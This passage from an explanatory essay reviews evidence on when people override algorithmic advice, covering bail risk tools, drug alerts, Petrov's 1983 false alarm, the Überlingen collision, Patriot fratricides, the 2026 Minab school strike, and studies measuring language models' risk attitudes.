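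Racial differences in how judges used the tool are harder to defend as judgement. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across the state, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities did widen in the courts that responded most to the tool. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. An override rate would not distinguish this leniency from leniency towards young defendants.

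The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), concludes that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young defendants. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, this would also have slightly increased reoffending.

### Why the effect fades

Virginia's judges seemed to use the score less over the years, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges didn't find it useful. The score couldn't have been very informative, since even a model the researchers built themselves explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

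Kentucky's experience was similar, and Stevenson and Doleac (2018) use the two states as case studies in a brief arguing that a risk tool's effects depend crucially on how judges use it. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examines more than a million Kentucky cases from before and after a 2011 law that made judges consider a risk score when setting bail. Judges changed how they set bail but returned to their old habits over time, and pretrial release rose only a little. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose slightly. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for trends that differed across the state.

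A trial that lasts a year or two could easily miss this kind of fading, which is the opposite of the usual fear that people will rely on a machine more and more. However, both states used simple scores with no supporting argument, and judges had long-standing views about the cases. People might come to rely more over time on a tool that saves them an hour of work.

Judges may also use a score to protect themselves from blame. Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders that could only raise the upper end of the recommended sentence, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall. In interviews, judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score let judges be lenient with less political risk. They didn't test this directly, but the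 Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* also suggests that decision-makers may tend to be harsh because the mistakes this causes stay hidden.

Albright found a similar effect in bail records in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others, and a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright interprets this to mean that the recommendation changed the consequences of the decision for the judge. If so, a recommendation to release can influence a judge even if the judge learns nothing from the underlying score.

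Public scrutiny can make judges harsher. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often did not make the judges' decisions noticeably better.

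### Judges whose overrides help

A fair test of overrides has to control for differences in how strict judges want to be. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) does this using data on 62 bail judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

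For each judge $j$, the researchers calculated

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)},$$

where $M_j$ is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the share who would have done so if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but jails more of them has a $\Delta_j$ of zero. A positive value means that the judge's disagreements about *who* is risky made things worse.

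The second term involves people the judge jailed, so the selective labels problem applies again. Angelova and colleagues addressed it by using data from judges who released nearly everyone below a given score. They plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, fitted a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the remaining 10% did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Roughly 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although the margin of error runs from about 40% to nearly 100%. They report the same 90% and 10% in the later version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

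The central estimate implies that jailed defendants would have been safer than released ones, which is hard to believe. It holds that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if released, compared with 15.9% of those who actually were released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, only about 9% of those jailed would have misbehaved. But the 14.7% could be off by about two points in either direction, and at the top of that range the jailed defendants would have been riskier than the released ones. The finding that judges do worse than the algorithm is better supported than the finding that they do worse than chance.

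Angelova and colleagues also considered the objection that judges may have other aims. The results barely changed when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. They also repeated the analysis within groups of similar age, race, education or severity of charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Leniency towards all young defendants might make a judge look like a poor forecaster overall, but it can't explain why the judge picks the wrong young defendants to release.

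### What the better judges do differently

Angelova and colleagues compared judges who override the algorithm well with those who override it badly. They defined the better group generously, including any judge with more than a 10% chance of beating the algorithm. On average, these judges reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, while the others increased it by 3.5 points.

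Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at the same levels of risk and for defendants with similar criminal records. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although these facts do little to predict misconduct. They were also more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whom a court officer had flagged as a threat, although these facts do predict misconduct.

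The weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the four shifts after they handled the case of a defendant arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and the better judges' rate didn't change. Across all the judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white ones.

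In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, and less to race. They were also more likely to order supervision or drug and alcohol conditions instead of money bail. Some of their advantage may therefore come from the conditions they set for the people they released rather than from better predictions about whom to release.

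These differences are suggestive but explain little. When the researchers coded the extra facts in the court reports and used them to predict decisions, those facts accounted for almost none of the better judges' 1.5-point advantage. The judges also had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the report. They usually decided before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. Judges who question defendants at length might learn more, though the extra information could be useful or misleading.

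### When the score itself is wrong

The bail judges mostly failed to notice when the algorithm was wrong about someone, but call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault fed the model some wrong inputs, so the workers saw miscalculated scores.

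De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers had changed their behaviour when the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The difference from the bail judges is probably that people may be fairly good at catching broken software but poor at improving on software that works. A worker who has just listened to the caller and can look up the family's history has a good chance of noticing that a score of 3 makes no sense. The bail judges' algorithm was working properly, so to beat it they had to find patterns in human behaviour that it had missed.

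However, the study doesn't show that rejecting a faulty score meant making the right decision about a child, and the outcomes for families nobody investigated are as hard to see as those of jailed defendants.

### Dismissed alerts

Overrides are most common in hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drugs that interact badly. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Most alerts don't point to a real danger to the patient, so a high override rate doesn't show that doctors are careless.

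Suppose that 50 out of every 1,000 alerts do, and that missing one is nine times as bad as acting on a false alarm. The decision threshold is then 10%. The average alert has only a 5% chance of being right, so a doctor who knows nothing else should dismiss it. A doctor who reads each alert and knows the patient might act on 100 of them, including 40 of the 50 that matter. Compare this doctor with a colleague who clicks every alert away unread:

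| | Alerts dismissed | Dismissals that were right | Real dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each alert | 900 | 99% | 10 |
| Dismisses all without reading | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |

Both doctors dismiss nearly everything, and nearly all of their dismissals are right, but one misses five times as many dangers as the other. A hospital that tracks only the dismissal rate, or the share of dismissals that were justified, could easily fail to tell the two apart.

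Reviewers can instead judge whether individual overrides were appropriate. In a 2014 study of about 157,000 alerts in outpatient care, Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode just over half, and reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. The reviewers usually approved of overriding allergy warnings but usually disapproved of overriding warnings about patients with poor kidney function. A hospital with similar results could switch off many of its allergy warnings, which might make doctors more willing to read the rest.

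### Finding good overriders in advance

If some people's overrides help and most people's do harm, an agency would want to know whom to trust before giving anyone discretion. How often someone overrides is a poor guide. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees, but they found no such link among the bail judges.

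A judge's background also did little to predict who would do well. Years of experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor were not predictive. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but with so many characteristics tested, one could easily stand out by chance.

Past performance is a more promising guide to which judges override the algorithm well. Angelova and colleagues divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier cases predicted performance one point worse than the algorithm's, the judge's later performance was 0.69 points worse on average. Skill at overriding therefore seems to be a lasting trait and not just luck.

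Measuring the harm from one judge's overrides takes many cases. The average judge in the study released about 500 people in three and a half years. At a misconduct rate of 16%, chance alone could move that judge's rate by about 3 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average harm from overrides. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 5,000 released defendants per judge, or more than thirty years of work at the same pace, and both the algorithm and the judge would change in that time. Angelova and colleagues say that their estimates are generally too imprecise to rate individual judges.

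A doctor who sees dozens of alerts a day would build up a record much faster, provided that the hospital recorded the exact advice the doctor saw, the version of the software that produced it, the doctor's own view before seeing it, the reason for each override, and what happened to the patient. Some cases would also need to reach doctors more or less at random, because otherwise a specialist who gets the hardest patients will seem bad at judging when to override the advice.

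The reason for the override is probably the easiest of these to collect, and it would help distinguish a judge who thinks the score is wrong from one who accepts the score but won't jail a teenager. Researchers can check only the first judgment against outcomes.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the research on courts in 2026 and found only limited evidence on when overrides improve decisions, nearly all of it from a few tools in the United States. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on the characteristics of released defendants who went on to misbehave. This might teach judges which facts matter, but they would never hear about the people they jailed and should have released. An agency that tried it would have to check whether its judges were becoming more accurate or just harsher.

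## Accident and incident reports

Court and hospital records cover thousands of decisions but contain little detail about each one. Accident investigators instead reconstruct a single decision from recordings, logs and interviews, sometimes second by second. Their reports can therefore describe pressures that experimenters seldom reproduce, such as having less than a minute to decide, receiving opposite orders from two authorities, or fearing blame for a mistake.

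### A false alarm in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and it gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov's job was to assess the alarm and report to his superiors, and he correctly told them it was false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently set off the sensors.

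Petrov later explained his reasons in interviews, including one with David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in 1999. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was new, and he didn't think it was ready for use. Ground radar showed no missiles, though this was weak evidence at first because they would have taken some minutes to come within range.

A rough calculation shows why the first two reasons were good. Suppose a faulty new system produces an alarm like this on one night in 1,000, and a real attack comes on one night in 100,000. An alarm then has about a 1% chance of being real. If false alarms usually show a handful of missiles, but only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few, the chance falls to about one in 10,000. Nobody knew the true figures in 1983. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had thought the odds were about even.

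Stanislav Petrov had no authority to launch a nuclear strike, though retellings often credit him with refusing to launch one. How close the world came to war is disputed. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from several systems. The American nuclear analyst Bruce Blair saw more danger, because he thought Soviet leaders at the time expected an attack and were ready to retaliate quickly.

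Accounts also differ on whether Petrov reasoned that the alarm was false or followed a hunch. He mentioned both the number of missiles and a funny feeling in his gut, but he was recalling the night many years later, knowing he had been right.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes had a working collision-avoidance system, TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units exchange signals and direct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

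Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published its report in 2004. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet. About 43 seconds before the collision, a controller in Zurich noticed the danger and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them again to descend, without knowing about the TCAS instructions. Both aircraft kept descending and collided.

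The aircraft met at about 34,900 feet. The altitudes give a rough idea of what would have happened if the crews had chosen differently:

| Tupolev crew obeys | Boeing crew obeys | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS (climb) | TCAS (descend) | They pass well apart |
| TCAS (climb) | Controller (no instruction, so stay level) | The Tupolev passes above |
| Controller (descend) | Controller (stay level) | The Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |
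| Controller (descend) | TCAS (descend) | They collide |

Either rule would have saved both aircraft if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev's captain had good reason to trust a controller who could see the traffic on radar, but he could not know that the other crew was following instructions from a different source. The calculations about when to override an algorithm assume that the result depends on one person's choice. Here it depended on two crews who couldn't consult each other, so following the same rule mattered more than either captain's skill.

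The crews had no shared rule for what to do when TCAS and a controller disagreed. The BFU found that international and national regulations, company procedures and the TCAS maker's instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an additional aid. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in 2001 after one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed a controller, but the international rules had not changed by the summer of 2002.

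In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it. This is a better rule than having every pilot follow the controller, because the TCAS units coordinate directly with each other and a controller may be busy or looking at old radar data. The rule leaves pilots almost no discretion, which would be a bad idea in most of the decisions examined so far. It makes more sense here because a pilot who overrides TCAS can make the other pilot's correct maneuver dangerous, while a doctor who overrides an algorithm doesn't usually have that effect on someone else's decision.

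### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them as aircraft or missiles, and can fire at them with little human involvement. On 23 March a battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radar missile and killed its two crew members. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy Hornet, killing the pilot.

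The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably broken. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, which homes in on radars, so the operators thought they were the target. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but hadn't focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. The board thought that if the operators had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

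The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion in 2005 in *Patriot System Performance*. It judged the system a success against ballistic missiles but described its operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles.

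With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, even a tiny error rate is dangerous. If Patriot had misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the "missiles" would have been friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

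More involvement would help only if the operators had evidence to check the system's output against. Petrov could consider the number of missiles reported and the lack of radar confirmation, whereas a Patriot crew with a faulty transponder signal, poor communications and a minute to act had much less information. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, has argued that crews need deep expertise to supervise such a system, and that routine drills don't provide it.

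### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll.

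The Pentagon has investigated the strike but not published its findings. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections. Paro and Yirak write in *Palantalk* that it was still unreleased in late November. Most of what the public knows about AI's role therefore comes from unnamed officials.

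*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, is the fullest account and draws on interviews with people involved in the inquiry. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images suggest that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

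The site then went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and planning operations, along with other potential targets, and came out among those recommended for the first day. This doesn't establish that Maven nominated the school. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, reports that a former senior defence official warned the *Washington Post* against assuming so, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. Maven may have found the target, raised its priority, or carried an old entry forward. Maven also used Claude, Anthropic's language model. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

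Officials disagree about what went wrong between people and software. Those who spoke to Bloomberg said some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* recounts that three sources told CNN the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, which people ignored for "expediency".

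Both accounts could be true, particularly if they concern different software or staff, but they suggest different remedies. If people took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound, they needed to know what the software didn't check. If they dismissed warnings on the screen, the problem was closer to that of the doctors who click away drug alerts, and another warning might not help much.

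Palantir denies that its software was at fault. According to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*, the company's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS in October that Bloomberg's reporting was wrong. He said the likely cause was "human error" but advised waiting for the final investigation. Palantir has since added AI checks for stale or inconsistent intelligence. Sankar also said that one person could now do in four hours what had taken 50 people two weeks. If he is right, far fewer people would have the chance to notice a detail such as a football pitch.

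American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and preparatory work that once took hours took minutes. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. Officials who criticised the cuts couldn't say whether a review would have saved the school.

Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That seems likely, but it doesn't establish how long the person had to decide, what they saw or whether they could realistically have refused.

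### Who takes the blame

In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a technological system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over what happened. This protects the reputations of the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Her examples include the safety driver in the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

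The Überlingen crash partly fits the idea. The controller, Peter Nielsen, was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice his employer had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning on his screen and the main telephone lines, so controllers in Germany who saw the danger couldn't reach him. In February 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed Nielsen. But in its report three months later, the BFU also blamed the company's management and the confused rules, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of the company's managers.

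The Patriot reviews fit the idea of a moral crumple zone less well. The operators fired, or let the system fire, but the two official reviews put much of the responsibility on classification rules, training, communications and design. Petrov is a borderline case, even though he made the right call. He said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm, and that rewarding him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty system.

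No individual operator has so far been publicly singled out for the error at Minab. "Human error" could mean the analyst whose note led to no action, the staff who didn't check an old file, or the leaders who wanted 1,000 targets in a day. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reported that former military officials also blamed humans, not AI. Blaming humans protects the software, much as Elish would predict, but blaming AI could just as easily protect the people who set the pace and cut the safeguards. Human Rights Watch (2026) rejected the idea that the strike was a blameless mistake, and the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime.

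Elish's idea is therefore useful as a warning about how blame can fall, but it doesn't reliably predict who will be blamed. Thorough investigations seem to help because they examine causes beyond the last person to act, but they take time, and the public may have settled on a culprit long before the report appears. At Minab, the organisation under investigation controls when the report will be released.

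### The cases nobody writes up

Petrov is famous because his override was right. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would also have been right that night, so one success can't show that someone is good at telling false alarms from real ones. The Tupolev's crew also set aside a machine's warning in favour of other evidence, and the result was a disaster.

When people follow a machine's advice and things go well, there is almost no record of it. If two crews follow TCAS and land safely, there is no wreckage to examine and usually no book or film. Anyone who learned about automation only from famous incidents would read about Petrov's good judgement and the Patriot crews' misplaced trust, and might conclude that people should override machines much more often. The court records are evidence against that conclusion, since most bail judges' overrides made their decisions worse.

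Hindsight adds another distortion. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how a historical episode ended rate that ending as more likely than people who don't know it do. The painted walls in Minab look like an unmistakable warning now, but judging how clear they were beforehand would require knowing how many of the other targets had equally old files, how many of those files were accurate, and how many sites the staff had correctly removed from the list.

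This kind of question is easier to answer in aviation than in the military, because flight recorders capture uneventful flights as well as crashes. An airline can count how often its pilots follow a TCAS instruction and see what happens when they do. A military command could keep a similar record of the targets its staff questioned, including those that were correctly identified in the database.

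## Tests of language models' own attitudes to risk

In Dane County, a fixed formula turns risk scores into bail recommendations, so the county's tolerance for misbehaviour is written down. A language model that recommends surgery or waiting also trades one risk against another, but without a written rule for how much risk to accept. A doctor who follows its advice accepts the model's tolerance for risk without knowing what it is, and a hospital that delegates the decision to the model accepts it for every patient.

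Researchers have tried to measure language models' tolerance for risk by giving them choices to make. In this work, "risk averse" describes a pattern in a model's answers and doesn't imply that the model fears anything.

### Measuring risk tolerance through choices

Economists often infer a person's attitude to risk from their choices between gambles, which avoids relying on how the person describes themselves. A common formula for the value of an investment is

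$$V = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}s^2,$$

where $m$ is the expected return, $s$ is the standard deviation (how widely the return varies) and $\lambda$ is the investor's risk aversion. Someone with a $\lambda$ of zero cares only about the average return.

Suppose one investment returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Their values are $0.05 - 0.005\lambda$ and $0.12 - 0.02\lambda$, which are equal when $\lambda$ is about 4.7. Anyone who picks the 12% investment therefore has a $\lambda$ below 4.7. If the safer investment returned 8% instead of 5%, the values would be equal when $\lambda$ is about 2.7. Someone who picks the riskier investment in the original pair and the safer one in the new pair must have a $\lambda$ between 2.7 and 4.7, and more questions would narrow the range.

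Papers use different formulas, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2),$$

with the expected return $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ in percentage points. On this scale, an investor is indifferent between the 5% and 12% investments when $\beta$ is about 0.0167. That looks tiny beside 4.7, but it describes indifference between the same two investments.

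A formula like this will produce a number for any set of choices, including random ones, so researchers should first check that it predicts what the model chooses. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) did this by recording the choices of six small open models between pairs of lotteries, fitting a wide range of formulas to each model's choices, and testing the best one on new pairs. It predicted 94% of one Llama model's choices but only 60% of those made by a reasoning model built on Llama, where random guessing would get about 50%. The two models trained to follow instructions were the most predictable.

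All six models scored in the "average" band for risk tolerance on a standard 13-question survey from personal finance. So a model can get an average score on a questionnaire even if no known formula describes its choices well.

### The same ranking in three tasks

A model might act boldly because it sees little danger, or because it sees the danger and accepts it. If two triage nurses both rate a patient's danger at 60 out of 100 but only one calls for immediate treatment, they differ in their attitude to risk. If one rates the danger at 80 and the other at 40, they differ in how they perceive the risk.

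Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate the two. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks:

- steering a drone across a grid with walls and an unseen wind
- watching a simulated patient's vital signs and choosing one of five levels of urgency
- dividing money among three assets after seeing how their prices had moved

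Participants rated the danger in each task from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted their actions into five levels, from most cautious to most aggressive, and fitted a curve linking each participant's ratings to their actions. They used the curve's average height, between 1 and 5, as the measure of the participant's risk attitude.

Most models behaved consistently when they met the same situation repeatedly. At a given level of rated danger, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its most common action in 99.7% of trials, averaged over the three tasks. For Grok 4 the figure was 80.3%. The models ranked as follows, with 1 the most cautious:

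| Rank | Drone | Triage and investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| 4 | Qwen3 Max | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 Max |
| 6 | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 |

The five models other than Grok 4 rank in the same order in every task. Sun and colleagues measure this agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. They report a W of 1.00 for the five models (p = 0.017). With Grok 4 included, W falls to about 0.62, and agreement that strong would arise by chance roughly one time in ten.

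Dropping a model after seeing that it doesn't fit the pattern is usually a bad sign, but luck is still unlikely to explain the agreement among the other five. If the rankings were random, the chance that any five of the six models would rank in the same order in all three tasks would be at most about 1 in 2,400.

Grok 4 is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the result, because it was the most cautious model with patients and money and the most aggressive with the drone. Someone who had tested it only on triage and investment would have badly misjudged how it would fly the drone. Its answers also varied more than most models' did, but that would not have been a reliable warning. Qwen3 Max's danger ratings in the drone task varied twice as much as Grok 4's, and its rank hardly changed between tasks.

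### What the ratings and actions measure

Even a perfectly stable ranking of models might not reflect their attitudes to risk, because models may use the 0–100 scale differently. Suppose two models would treat every patient identically, but one consistently reports a danger of 70 where the other reports 50. The model with the higher numbers will look more aggressive, because its patients are less sick at any given rating. If it uses high numbers in all three tasks, it will look aggressive in all three. Sun and colleagues don't correct for this, so it could explain part of the stable order.

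The drone task has further problems. Participants rated the danger after the flight, so a reckless pilot who had hit several walls might well have called the route dangerous. The measure of caution was how often the drone moved up or down instead of forward while the wind was blowing. But the wind pushed the drone backwards or forwards, so moving up or down couldn't undo the push. A drone going around a wall would also have counted as cautious.

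In the investment task, someone who dislikes risk might still buy the most volatile asset because they expect its price to rise. The rating covered the danger of the market as a whole, not the return the participant expected from each asset.

Sun and colleagues also found that the models' attitudes to risk fell in a narrower band than people's, and they suggest that training on human feedback pulls models towards an average. This may be true, but they compared six models with 100 people, and a smaller sample usually spans a narrower range. If risk attitudes follow a bell curve, six people picked at random would cover only about half the range of the full 100. A fairer test would compare the six models with many random groups of six people.

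### Risk-averse models that still take the risk

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on a narrower task. Each question offered two investments, described only by expected return and standard deviation, and the model had to answer "A" or "B" immediately. Before a language model produces a word, it gives every candidate a score, and the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" fixes the odds:

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \kappa\,(V_A - V_B).$$

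Here $\kappa$ measures how strongly the model responds to a difference in value. The researchers read these scores directly from the seven open models. For the five closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they asked the same questions many times and estimated the odds from the answers.

All twelve models were risk averse, in the sense that they would take extra risk only for some extra return, with a $\beta$ between 0.0031 and 0.0114. These values are all below 0.0167, so the formula implies that every model would choose the 12% investment over the 5% one, even though its standard deviation is twice as high. A cautious saver might require a higher return for the same risk.

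The models' choices were coherent in several ways. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. They rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The models did much worse when the researchers changed things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options.

To test whether models favour an option because of its position, Buchanan and Foster offered two identical investments and also asked each ordinary question twice, with the options swapped. Most of the models strongly favoured one position when the investments were identical, which is harmless in itself because either answer gives the same result. But in pairs where more return came with more risk, the open models picked the same position before and after the swap 14% of the time, and 42% of the time when the two investments were close in value.

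The estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, show how listing order can change which option a model is more likely to choose. At its estimated $\beta$, the 12% investment is worth about 3.2 points more than the 5% one, but being listed first is worth about 4.5 points. The model would choose the 12% investment about 57% of the time if it came first and 49% of the time if it came second. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, has a much larger $\kappa$ and would choose the 12% investment more than 99.9% of the time in either position.

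Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds between those two. For Gemma 4, the typical shift multiplied or divided the odds by about 15. Gemma 4's odds in the example are about 2,000 to 1, so even dividing them by 15 would rarely change its answer. Buchanan and Foster point out that this instability matters mainly when a model is close to indifferent. People are also most likely to want advice in those cases.

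### How far the two papers conflict

Sun and colleagues describe risk attitude as a property of the model, while Buchanan and Foster find that it depends partly on how someone asks the question. Both can be right, because Sun and colleagues used one wording for each task and didn't test others. Buchanan and Foster tried three wordings on their open models. The last column is the number of points that being listed first adds to an investment's value under the standard wording:

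| Model | $\beta$, standard wording | $\beta$, compact wording | $\beta$, neutral wording | Gain from being listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 4.5 |
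| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 3.9 |

The compact wording gives the same facts with less conversational framing, but with it the smaller Llama goes from being the second most risk-averse model to almost risk neutral. The three rankings agree less (Kendall's W is about 0.48) than those of Sun and colleagues' six models did across three different tasks. Several of the seven models have similar values of $\beta$, so a small change can reorder them. Large commercial models may also be steadier. Even so, a ranking measured with one prompt might not hold for another.

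Knowing which company made a model isn't a reliable guide to its attitude to risk either. GPT-5.2 was more aggressive than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all three of Sun and colleagues' tasks, but GPT-4o was more risk averse than Claude 4.6 Sonnet in the investment questions. These results don't contradict each other, because the versions and tasks were different, but they suggest that testing one version is of little use for predicting how the next will behave.

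When Buchanan and Foster let four small models explain their reasoning before answering, the effect of the options' order on the odds grew in all four. Risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two. Larger models built for reasoning might do better, but the main experiment did not include them.

### A cautious answer to an old paradox

A model's answers can look human without changing as a person's would. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, tested this with the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins \$2 if that happens on the first toss, \$4 if it happens on the second, \$8 on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are

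$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 4 + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots,$$

which is infinite. Yet people will usually pay only a small amount to play.

Most of the 28 models in the study also made modest bids, which looks like ordinary human caution. At one setting for the randomness of their answers, 26 of them gave a finite bid, and the median was \$10.

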